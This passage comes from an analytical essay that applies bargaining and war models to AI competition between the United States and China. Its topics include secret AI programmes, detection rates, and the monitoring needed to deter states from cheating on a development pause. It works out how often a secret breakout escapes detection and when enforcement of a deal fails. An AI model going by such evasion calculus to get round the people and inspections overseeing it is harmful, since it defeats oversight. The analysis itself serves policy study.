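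A penalty that large is hard to find. A public promise puts the leader's reputation at stake, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and a country with overwhelming power may not care what others think of it. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising. For instance, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

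A deposit like this has to be worth more to the leader than domination, and AI may make the leader so rich that it can easily afford to lose the chips. The leader might also take them back by force. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. They present these ideas as speculation, and nobody has tried anything similar on this scale.

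They also consider penalties that take effect automatically, such as a switch that cuts the power to military data centres if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked in a loosely similar way, since UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm would do far more harm if it shut down a data centre than if it restored sanctions, and an adversary might try to cause one.

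A leader could go further and make aggression impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest list serious obstacles. Developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably. A system that is itself harmless may still help invent a weapon or build an unrestricted successor. An outsider would also have to confirm that no other system exists.

In their last calculation, a change of government may also make a restrained leading state aggressive before it gains its advantage. If the rival would lose 100 from exploitation and 20 from war, it waits only when it puts the chance of such a change at 20 per cent or less. This assumes that the new government would exploit its advantage. It would do so only if it gained more than the penalty, so a penalty large enough to deter any plausible successor would also solve this problem.

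The games require strong reassurance because they assume a decisive advantage. A real rival would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether the United States would use it. If the rival gives each of these an even chance, conditional on the ones before, the chance of the worst outcome is 12.5 per cent, already below the 20 per cent at which a war makes sense. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent war, but it would not prevent sabotage. Sabotage that is certain to work and lowers the rival's payoff by 5 is worthwhile at any chance above 5 per cent. A promise that prevents a war may therefore not stop attacks on the leader's data centres.

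### Paying to keep the peace

In the power-shift example, peace fails at 90 per cent even though both sides could do better than war. B can offer A all of today's 100, but that isn't enough. If B also has money from elsewhere, it can pay A another 10 to 30 today. A then gets at least the 130 it expects from war, and B keeps at least the 50 it expects.

*Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) shows that this holds generally. In its model, two countries face each other in every period, and either can be expected to grow stronger. Neither can commit to future actions. If there is no limit on what one can pay the other, and both know each other's strength, they never fight. War destroys something, so peace always leaves enough for a payment that both prefer to war. The inability to make lasting promises therefore causes war only when payments are limited.

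The payment may have to be very large, however. In the earlier case, each side would lose a year's worth of the prize by fighting, δ is 0.95 and B's chance of winning rises from 30 to 50 per cent. B would have to give up its whole share in the first year and also pay A between about 1.6 and 3.6 years' worth of the entire prize. It would have to pay before the shift, while still the weaker side. Baliga and Sjöström point out in their later survey that borrowing doesn't help, because a state that can't commit to a treaty can't commit to repaying a loan either.

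China and the United States both have large economies outside AI, so each has something to offer the other. If China is catching up, it could offer market access or critical minerals in return for America agreeing not to press its lead. If America's lead is growing, it would have to compensate China for not attacking American data centres. Domestic politics might limit such concessions well before economic resources did, particularly if the concessions looked like tribute.

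Chips are an obvious thing for the United States to offer, but they also make the recipient stronger. Baliga and Sjöström give an example in which A and B bargain over a resource. B's chance of winning a war is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the resource, and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. In a one-off bargain, war is unavoidable if B starts with less than a sixth of the resource, because any share large enough to satisfy B would make it so much stronger that A would rather fight than hand it over.

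If the two sides meet repeatedly, A can avoid the war by giving up the resource in small amounts. With δ at 0.9 and a starting share of 10 per cent, the solution raises B's share to 19 per cent in the first period, then 27, then 35, until it approaches 82 and A has given up most of what it had. B accepts each transfer and stays peaceful because another will follow. An agreement that released advanced chips in small annual batches would follow the same pattern.

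Conceding resources in small slices works only if strength grows smoothly with resources. Fearon gives the example of two states divided by a mountain range or a river, where a foothold on the far side brings a sudden military advantage. A capability threshold in AI could have the same effect. Suppose B has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war while it holds less than 40 per cent of the computing power, and an 80 per cent chance once it holds more. If both sides are patient, B won't settle for less than 40 per cent, because it expects to gain more from war. A won't let B reach 40 per cent, because it would then face a much stronger rival in every later negotiation. No transfer of chips can satisfy both sides, because one that keeps B below the threshold leaves B willing to fight, and one that takes B across it is worse for A than fighting at once.

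## When strength cannot be observed

The power-shift examples and Skaperdas's basic model both assume that each side knows exactly how strong the other is, but governments negotiating over AI would know much less.

### Four kinds of ignorance

A government may not know how much effort its rival is making, because the rival can hide a research programme or a training run. Or it may see the effort but not the results, as when satellites show a data centre but not what the models inside can do. Two governments with the same facts may still disagree about how effort leads to victory, for example if one thinks chips decide the race and the other thinks algorithms do. Finally, both may admit that they don't know how effort leads to victory.

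| What is unknown | Effect on the bargaining range |
|---|---|
| The rival's effort | A range exists, but there may be no split that the rival would accept at every strength it might have and that the other side would offer |
| The rival's results | The same |
| The formula, and the two sides hold different beliefs about it | The range can disappear |
| The formula, and the two sides hold the same beliefs about it | The range is unaffected until somebody learns more |

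Uncertainty about strength does the least harm when both sides share it. Suppose A's chance of winning is either 40 or 80 per cent, and both sides think these equally likely. They can bargain as if it were 60 per cent, and with a prize of 100 and a loser's cost of 20, the bargaining range is again 52 to 72. Trouble arises if A's true chance becomes known while the deal is in force.

Not knowing a rival's costs is also fairly harmless, because it only makes the edges of the range uncertain. Suppose both sides know that B has a 40 per cent chance of winning and that a fight would cost A 5, but A doesn't know whether it would cost B 5 or 20. The least B would accept is then 35 or 20. A split of 60 to 40 satisfies B either way, and Baliga and Sjöström show that dividing the prize in proportion to strength always works in such cases. A may still gamble if it can make a final offer. Offering B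 35 leaves A with 65 for certain, while offering 20 gives A 80 if B's cost is high and a war worth 55 if it is low. If the two costs are equally likely, the lower offer is worth 67.5 to A on average, so A accepts an even chance of war. A mediator who proposed 60 to 40 could prevent this.

No mediator can guarantee peace if the hidden fact is B's strength and fighting is cheap. Suppose B's chance of winning is either 20 or 60 per cent, A thinks these equally likely, and a fight costs each side 5. A strong B demands 55. A weak B can claim to be strong, so a deal that rules out war must offer 55 to both, which leaves A with 45. But A expects 55 from fighting a rival of unknown strength, so it refuses. Baliga and Sjöström's formula puts the chance of war at no less than one third here, however the two sides negotiate. Peace can be guaranteed only if

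cA + cB ≥ (1 − h)(pH − pL)

where cA and cB are the costs of fighting as shares of the prize, h is the probability that B is strong, and pH and pL are B's chances of winning when strong and when weak. In the example, the combined cost would have to be 20 instead of 10.

Greater decisiveness makes this problem worse because a small lead in effort is then worth more. Suppose A thinks B's effective effort is equally likely to match its own or to be half as large. At a decisiveness of 1, B's chance of winning is 50 or 33 per cent, and a combined cost of about 8 is enough to guarantee peace. The required cost rises to 15 at a decisiveness of 2 and to about 25 at 10.

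### When both sides expect to win

Suppose the prize is 100 and each side puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent. If a fight costs each side c whatever the outcome, each demands at least 70 − c. Both demands fit within the prize only if

2 × (70 − c) ≤ 100

so c must be at least 20. The combined cost of 40 equals the amount by which the two estimates, taken together, exceed 100 per cent.

A cost C that only the loser bears must be much larger to make a deal possible, because each side thinks it will probably escape it. Each side then demands 70 − 0.3C, so C must be at least 67. In a race where both sides accept that there is a risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing, the risk must be at least 29 per cent.

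In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks how rational leaders could reach such estimates. Emotion can bias them, and the world is complicated enough that analysts with the same facts can reach different conclusions. But under a strict definition of rationality, people with the same information should hold the same beliefs, so he accepts only private information as a fully rational cause. Private information alone is not a complete explanation, because the two sides could share what they know and agree on the odds. They don't, because each has an incentive to misrepresent its strength. If claiming to be strong won concessions, a weak state would claim it too, so a rival could learn nothing from the claim.

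His main example is the Russo-Japanese War. Just before the war began in 1904, Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan too weak to attack. Japan could not correct this mistake because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

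An AI developer faces a similar choice, because a convincing demonstration of a new system might win concessions but could also show rivals what is possible and help them copy it. A government might exaggerate its lead to improve its terms, or hide it to avoid alarming a rival that could sabotage its data centres. Since both motives are plausible, an outsider who hears a modest claim can't tell whether the real lead is larger or smaller.

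Actions can reveal a state's strength better than words, but Fearon points out that the convincing ones carry risks. An action is convincing only if a weaker or less determined state would avoid it. Creating a real danger of war meets this condition, so a state may do so deliberately to prove its strength.

### The dispute over mutual optimism

If A discovers that B is also eager to fight, A should consider that B may know something it doesn't. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued that two rational sides with the same starting beliefs cannot go to war merely because both are optimistic, provided that either one can prevent the war by settling. Each side's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength, and once both take this into account, they cannot both expect to gain from a costly fight. A similar argument in finance holds that rational traders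 can't all profit by betting against each other on private information.

Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar objected in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that the result depends on the assumption that war requires both sides' consent. In the usual bargaining models, one side can start a war alone, and mutual optimism can then cause war.

When peace needs the consent of both sides, the reasoning reverses. A's choice of peace matters only if B also chooses peace, which B is more likely to do when weak. That encourages A to fight. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to a market for used goods, where a buyer's offer matters only if the seller is willing to sell, and that willingness suggests the quality is poor.

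Their model shows how far this can go. Suppose each side privately knows its own strength, A's chance of winning can lie anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent, and a fight costs each side 5 out of a prize of 100. An equal split is already in place, and either side can reject it by attacking. By their formula, each side attacks unless it is among the weakest quarter of the types it could be, so the chance of peace is only about 6 per cent. Better bargaining would help a great deal, but no procedure could bring the chance of war below 37.5 per cent. (These parameters are illustrative and describe very great uncertainty.)

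An AI race belongs with the second group of models because either side can race without the other's consent. Fey and Ramsay's argument therefore provides little reassurance about AI, though it does explain why a government should treat its rival's confidence as evidence.

Two sides that agree they are evenly matched can settle near an equal split. If they agree that one is stronger but disagree about how much stronger, there may be no split that guarantees peace. This result does not support the view that evenly matched rivals are the most likely to fight.

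Other scholars drop the assumption of common starting beliefs. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), Alastair Smith and Allan Stam let two sides hold different beliefs about their relative strength even though neither has secret information. Battles supply evidence that brings the beliefs closer together, and the war ends when the beliefs are close enough for a settlement. Skaperdas also doubts that rivals would always reach a common view by talking, since communication is costly and experience can be hard to convey.

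Before the First World War, British leaders based their confidence on financial power, and German leaders on military technology and strategy. Each could see the other's advantage, but they disagreed about which would matter. Similarly, the United States might count on its chips while China counts on efficient algorithms or on rapid use of AI in industry. Publishing more figures about chips would not settle this disagreement. New AI models could show both sides which inputs matter, as battles do in Smith and Stam's account, but without the destruction. However, if one model gave its owner a decisive advantage, the evidence would come too late for bargaining.

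*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Likewise, hidden strength can make AI talks more likely to fail, but we can't use it to predict whether a given round will fail.

### Suspicion of a secret programme

In the power-shift example, B's chance of winning rises whatever anyone does. But Debs and Monteiro point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which states choose to make. If rivals can see such an investment perfectly, the threat of attack deters it, and peace holds. The risk of war comes from investments that rivals might not detect.

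Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model this with two states. The suspect can invest in secret, and the new capability arrives one period later. Its rival detects a programme with probability d if there is one, and never raises a false alarm. The rival then either offers a settlement or launches a preventive war, which stops the programme. Let G be what the new capability would add to the suspect's bargaining position, k what the programme costs, and L what a war would destroy. War is possible if both of these hold:

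- G > L, so the rival would rather fight than let a known programme succeed;
- (1 − d)G > k, so the suspect would find a secret programme worthwhile if it could count on peace whenever the programme went undetected.

If the first condition fails, the rival tolerates the programme, and if the second fails, the suspect doesn't start one. When both hold, the suspect invests some of the time and its rival sometimes attacks without evidence, because neither side can be predictable. If the suspect never invested, its rival would stop attacking on suspicion, and the suspect would then want to invest. If it always invested, its rival would always attack, and investing would be pointless.

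As an illustration, let G be 40, L 20 and k 8. Debs and Monteiro's formulas then give:

| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance that the suspect invests | Chance of war | Share of wars against a state with no programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 78% | 43% |
| 50% | 67% | 73% | 27% |
| 70% | 77% | 69% | 11% |
| 80% or more | 0% | 0% | – |

The chance of war hardly falls as detection improves from 20 to 70 per cent, but it falls to zero at 80, because the suspect no longer finds a programme worth the cost. Moderately good intelligence mostly prevents mistaken wars. (The probabilities are high because the model offers no response between a settlement and a war.)

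The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it suspected Iraq of having programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles of such weapons.

Sabotage destroys less than war, which makes the first condition easier to meet. If an attack on data centres destroyed 5 instead of 20, then at a detection rate of 50 per cent the suspect would invest only 22 per cent of the time. But its rival would attack 64 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent of the attacks would hit a state with no secret programme. This assumes that sabotage stops a programme as reliably as war would.

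Debs and Monteiro also consider whether the rival could use concessions to persuade the suspect not to invest. In a longer version of the game, regular concessions can keep the peace because the suspect would lose them if its rival caught it investing. But they also give the rival a reason to attack, since winning a war would let it stop making concessions for some time. A more patient suspect demands larger concessions, and the arrangement can fail even if both states care a great deal about the future.

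The assumption that there are no false alarms is hard to accept for AI. A commercial data centre can look like a secret military one, and a state that has hidden nothing may still make a sudden discovery. A rival that cannot tell innocent activity from a secret programme would either attack more innocent targets than the table suggests or learn to ignore warnings.

### Does knowing more make a race safer?

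In an early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that the danger of an AI race grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

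For example, suppose there are two teams, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and losing is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because with any more the other team could win by taking fewer precautions. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises to 67 per cent.

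This race is extremely decisive, because the team with the slightest advantage is sure to win. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They found that teams have less reason to cut corners when they learn they are far apart, and more when they learn they are close. Whether this information makes the race more dangerous overall depends on how decisive the race is.

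The two effects also appear in an example simpler than their model. Suppose cutting corners adds 20 percentage points to a team's chance of winning if the teams are level, and nothing if they are far apart. If a team cuts corners and wins, there is a 10 per cent chance that its victory ends in disaster. Each team values only a safe victory and, before learning anything about capabilities, puts its chance of winning at one half.

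| How often the teams are level | Risk if neither knows | Risk if both know |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 10% | 5% |
| One time in five | 0% | 2% |

In the first row, a team with no information expects to gain 10 points by cutting corners, which is worth the risk, so both teams always do it. With information, they do it only when they are level. In the second row, the expected gain is only 4 points, so uninformed teams stay careful. Information makes things worse here because informed teams can tell when cutting corners is worth the risk.

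The example assumes that a team far behind stops trying to catch up. In Roussel and colleagues' "Subversion" case, however, the laggard cuts corners because it has little chance otherwise. If governments behave that way, news of a large gap is dangerous too.

These models also leave out negotiation. Information that makes an unregulated race riskier may still help the two sides agree on limits, by bringing their estimates of strength closer together. If they share it and the talks then fail, they face the riskier race. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* favours transparency about frontier capabilities on balance, but warns that a country might become more worried when it learns how advanced its rival is.

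### What can be measured in AI

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that outsiders can estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres from satellite images and public records. The algorithms running inside them and the capabilities of the resulting systems are much harder to observe, especially if developers keep their best models for internal use. Spies in a leading project could supply some of this information, but a government can't easily use their reports to persuade the other side.

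Public tests of released models are an imperfect substitute. A model's score can depend on the tools it may use, the time and computing power it gets, and the software that connects it to the task, so two honest testers can report different scores for the same model. A test also stops distinguishing the best systems once they all score close to the maximum. And a released model's score indicates only the minimum its developer can achieve, because the developer may have a better model it hasn't released.

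Even a perfect test score would not measure military strength. A model that solves difficult mathematical problems may be of little use to an army that has not connected it to its planning, sensors or weapons. The other side's defences also matter. Negotiators who agreed on every score could still disagree about who would win a conflict, or even who was ahead in the parts of the race they cared about.

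Bargaining depends less on the size of the remaining error than on how that error compares with the cost of failure. In the earlier example, where effective effort might be equal or half as large, a combined cost of only 8 was enough for a deal at a decisiveness of 1. Two governments can therefore tolerate fairly poor measurements if they both fear a race, but they need much better ones if they think a race is nearly safe.

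### Terms that survive a surprise

In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, Taylor (2024) asks when a division of resources can keep the peace even though relative strength may later change at random. In her model, a government offers rebels a share of the country's resources. The rebels' strength then rises or falls by an amount within known limits, and each side can accept the division or fight. Both sides see the change, so neither has private information.

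A division of the prize guarantees peace if each side would still accept its share after the largest possible shift in strength in its favor. If the two sides start with equal strength and the possible shifts are symmetric, an equal split guarantees peace as long as neither side's chance of winning can rise above 1/(2α), where α is the share of the prize that survives a fight. If fighting destroys more than half the prize, an equal split guarantees peace regardless of how strength shifts.

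Taylor's condition gives limits for two AI powers that start out equal, with a decisiveness of 1. A race with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe preserves 90 per cent of the prize on average.

| Share of the prize that survives | Highest chance of winning an equal split can withstand | Largest one-sided gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 25% |
| 80% | 63% | 67% |
| 60% | 83% | Fivefold |

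At a decisiveness of 2, the 25 per cent in the first row falls to about 12 per cent. As before, an equal split is most robust when both sides fear a race.

In Taylor's model, rivals who start unequal can withstand somewhat larger changes in strength, because the weaker one is unlikely to win a fight even after good luck. But even when a safe division exists, the side making the offer may not choose it. When uncertainty is low, the government gives the rebels enough to rule out war, and it gives them more as uncertainty grows. Beyond some point, it would have to give up too much, so it offers less and risks the rebels turning out to be strong enough to fight.

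Greater uncertainty hurts the government, but it helps the rebels as long as the government still offers them enough to guarantee peace. A laggard in AI could have the same reason to keep its progress hard to predict. The leader would want more openness, though perhaps not about its own best systems.

To use such terms, negotiators need to know how large a surprise could be. An army's strength rarely multiplies suddenly, but nobody has a reliable upper limit for the next improvement in AI. The two sides in Taylor's model also cannot renegotiate after the change, which is partly why they fight. AI negotiators could meet again after a breakthrough, so they don't need a single division that works in every case, but they do need a way to keep the peace until they agree on new terms.

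A mediator may help when strength is hidden rather than random. Baliga and Sjöström explain that direct negotiation can reveal facts that tempt one side to attack. A mediator can take confidential reports from both sides and recommend a settlement without disclosing everything in them. But a mediator cannot guarantee peace when fighting would do too little harm to the two sides. In an AI agreement, both governments would also have to trust the mediator with some of their most valuable secrets.

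### Betting on the disagreement

If the two sides openly disagree about what will happen, they can agree to let the outcome decide who gets more. Critch and Russell (2017) studied this in *Servant of Many Masters* for two parties who share control of one AI system. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Half a cake is worth 20 to each, and a whole cake 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split.

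More generally, they prove that when the parties' beliefs differ, a plan that cannot be improved for both must change the weight it gives each party's interests. It multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the system then observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.1. If they share beliefs, the weights never change.

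Similar terms could make agreement possible between two sides that each put their own chance of winning at 70 per cent. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a fight would leave each side 5 worse off. Each then demands 65, so no fixed split can satisfy both. They disagree about whether computing power or algorithms will decide the race. A puts the probability that it is computing power at 80 per cent, and B puts it at 20 per cent. Both accept that A would win with a probability of five in six if it is computing power, and that B would win with the same probability if it is algorithms. Together, these beliefs give each side its estimate of 70 per cent.

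They could agree that A gets 80 if the evidence favours computing power and 20 if it favours algorithms, with B getting the rest. Each then expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68, which is more than the 65 it expects from a fight. (The figures are illustrative.)

Critch and Russell caution that such a contract works only if the parties still honour it after the bet is settled. In this example they would, because the evidence that makes B lose the bet also lowers its chance of winning the race. If the evidence favours computing power, B gets 20, but a fight would now bring it only about 12. A gets 80, compared with about 78 from a fight. If the two sides had bet on something unrelated to strength, such as the score on a mathematics test, the loser could get 20 but still expect 65 from a fight, so it would abandon the deal.

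The method also requires, as Critch and Russell assume, that each party knows what the other believes and still does not want to change its mind. If A is keen to bet because it has secretly built a better model, B should refuse, just as rational traders avoid betting against someone with inside information. Bets can therefore help when two governments read the same evidence differently, but they can't replace knowledge of a hidden programme.

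Both sides must also agree in advance on a form of evidence that neither can manipulate. Manipulation is difficult to prevent in AI, since a developer could hold back a model or train one for the test. The bet must be settled before either side becomes strong enough to ignore the result, so a bet on an intermediate question, such as how much computing power a given capability will need next year, is safer than a bet on who will finally win.

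## Keeping the deal: secret advances and the price of monitoring

A deal that limits effort needs a way to detect breaches and a way to punish them. Breaches must be detected while there is still time to punish them. Monitoring also takes resources, and neither side will spend more on it than the agreement is worth.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out the least monitoring that would deter cheating on a joint pause in AI development, and the most monitoring the parties would pay for. In the paper's main example, a deal that both sides want at the start becomes too expensive to police after about a year and a half.

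### What a secret advance is worth

A leader and a follower agree to stop improving their AI systems while they continue safety research. They stop when AI can do machine learning engineering by itself, and either could secretly keep improving its systems.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for sole control of the technology. The countries share control equally if both pause or both develop AI. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither country develops AI, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do.

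| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country breaks out and its rival doesn't answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and acknowledges that the values he puts on survival and control are not based on evidence.

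An agreement adds four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race.
2. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each country either pauses or secretly advances.
4. If only one of them advances and monitoring reveals this within the response window, the other decides whether to restart its own programme or go on waiting.

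The threat in the last step is credible because the victim gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. Restarting recovers half of the control, worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. But the victim's costs also rise by 0.6, and it loses another 0.2 because its survival is less likely.

This reasoning fails if a race is too dangerous. With Gan's other figures unchanged, a victim would rather wait than join the race once the risk from a joint race exceeded about 53 per cent. The cheater would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. In most of the earlier models, a greater fear of catastrophe makes restraint easier to agree on, but here it can also remove the punishment that enforces the agreement.

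### How much monitoring is enough

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes detection for long enough and 1.0 if it doesn't. Complying brings 2.5. It therefore complies if

chance of escape × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which means a chance of escape of at most 68 per cent. Let m be the number of findings a month that monitoring would produce, on average, against a cheater. If findings arrive at random, the chance of escaping for a window of w months is e^(−mw), and the least monitoring that deters is

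m = ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.0319, or about one finding every 31 months.

Each country gets 1.5 more from a joint pause than from a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27 = 0.0556. The deal is possible because 0.0319 is below this upper limit, though at m = 0.0319 monitoring uses up more than half of each country's gain.

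Deterrence in this sense removes a country's reason to attempt a breakout but offers little protection if it attempts one anyway. At the threshold, a country that cheats succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Even with the most monitoring the parties would accept, it would succeed 51 per cent of the time. Reducing its chances to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they would accept.

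Calculating the threshold also requires knowing how much a breakout is worth. If it were worth 4 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require 0.058 findings a month from the first day, and the parties would refuse.

The bad outcome, in which both countries race, is still an equilibrium at any affordable level of monitoring. A country that expects the other to cheat gets a payoff between 0.6 and 1.0 if it waits, depending on whether it detects the cheating in time, and 1.0 for certain if it races.

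### Why the deal expires

The follower in Gan's example is six months behind, but it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, but as the gap closes it has less left to learn from the leader.

Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. Because of diminishing returns, their capacity for research doubles only once a year. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more research capacity and takes less time to catch up.

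| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed to deter it (findings a month) | Value of the deal after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the deal stops being worthwhile when the window falls below 6.89 months. This happens at month 18.9, even if nobody cheats. Unlike in the power-shift examples, the visible gap between the two countries' AI systems is the same in every row, so an inspector who compared only those systems would see no warning.

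The date is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Last month in which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
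| Equal rivals, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never holds |

The date in the second row depends on when the pause is scheduled to end. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 the follower no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

The window has to be measured differently for equal rivals, because a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. A deal can also be impossible between rivals that are closer but not equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for a deal at the baseline cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, a deal could at least begin.

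The main example may therefore be too optimistic about the United States and China if China depends less on American discoveries than Gan's follower does. Gan derived his 81 per cent from assumptions about the follower's lag and catch-up time, and nobody has measured it.

A more basic doubt is whether overtaking the paused leader is enough for a successful breakout, as Gan assumes. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day still loses the longer race, even if the leader stays paused for the full 36 months. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and the leader is the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. The expiry date matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it in a military confrontation.

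The catastrophe risks in the game are also milder than those in the simulation, where a race carries a risk of 80 per cent and a completed 36-month pause only 2.3 per cent. With the simulation's figures, the threat to restart isn't credible until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the deal then holds only until month 10.4. In a version with much lower risks, the threat is credible at once, but the pause achieves so little that the deal expires almost immediately.

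Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, but an agreement could limit it. If neither side added chips during a pause, the follower's catch-up time in the model would stay constant. Both sides would have to give up new commercial data centres as well as frontier training, and secret improvements in algorithms could still shorten the catch-up time.

### What this means for Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a proposal called "Plan A". As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

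Gan's dates all fall well short of five years, but they don't apply directly, because his pause lasts three years and starts when AI is less capable. Making the pause longer does not extend the deal. In a check that assumed slower AI progress and a 72-month pause, the deal still ended in month 19.

His formula for equal rivals can illustrate what a five-year pause would require, though the result is not a forecast for Plan A. If a 12-month lead is decisive, the window is 12 months at the start, 3.9 months after two years and about one month after four years. Deterrence after four years requires 0.36 findings a month, 11 times as many as at the start. The parties would pay for this only if monitoring cost about 15 per cent of Gan's baseline. Towards the end, the window roughly halves each year, so the cost of monitoring would have to halve each year too.

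Plan A would begin its pause with more capable AI, which could speed up a secret programme. In Gan's calibration, research with AI at the level of top experts is ten times as fast as with AI at the level where his own pause begins, for the same computing power. But inspectors could use that AI too, and by 2035 they would have had several years of practice. Whether a five-year pause could last depends on whether secret research or inspection improves faster, and nobody can say in advance which will. If the length of the pause is fixed and the inspection budget stays constant, success depends on luck.

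Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or restarting earlier. He also considers requiring both sides to do the same amount of safety research. In his illustration, this requirement cuts the risk under a joint pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which makes the deal more valuable and moves its end from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

### Terms for leaving

An agreement also needs rules for how it ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power used for training. He reviews earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds that none specifies a test for when its purpose has been achieved. Most of their exit clauses deal with a party that wants to leave early. The United States used one in 2002 to withdraw from the treaty limiting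 missile defences.

Each possible test for relaxing an AI limit has a weakness. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and developers can spend the last months preparing to advance quickly once the limit ends. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence, because the limit itself may have prevented them, and someone who wants the limit to stay could cause an accident. A council of experts could judge safety directly, but experts don't yet agree on what would be sufficient, and governments may not accept the council's answer.

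Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limit would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so that a signatory could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building one.

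If the limit ends after five years unless everyone agrees to extend it, a race is again the disagreement point, and the side that fears a race less can ask for better terms. Harstad argues that in climate treaties, an old limit should stay in force while the parties renegotiate. Applying that rule to an AI agreement would weaken the bargaining position of the side that fears a race less.

The notice period should also not apply to a state that has caught its rival cheating. In Gan's example, a victim that had to wait four months before restarting would need a catch-up time of 10.9 months for the deal to hold. The deal would then expire around month 4 instead of month 19.

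### Guarantees built into chips

Monitoring might become cheaper if the chips did some of it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed security processor that would sit alongside each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used, or block uses that an agreement prohibits.

They also give a simple condition for when a state would keep to such an agreement. Let the value of mutual compliance be 1, and let defeat and catastrophe both be worth 0. A state complies if

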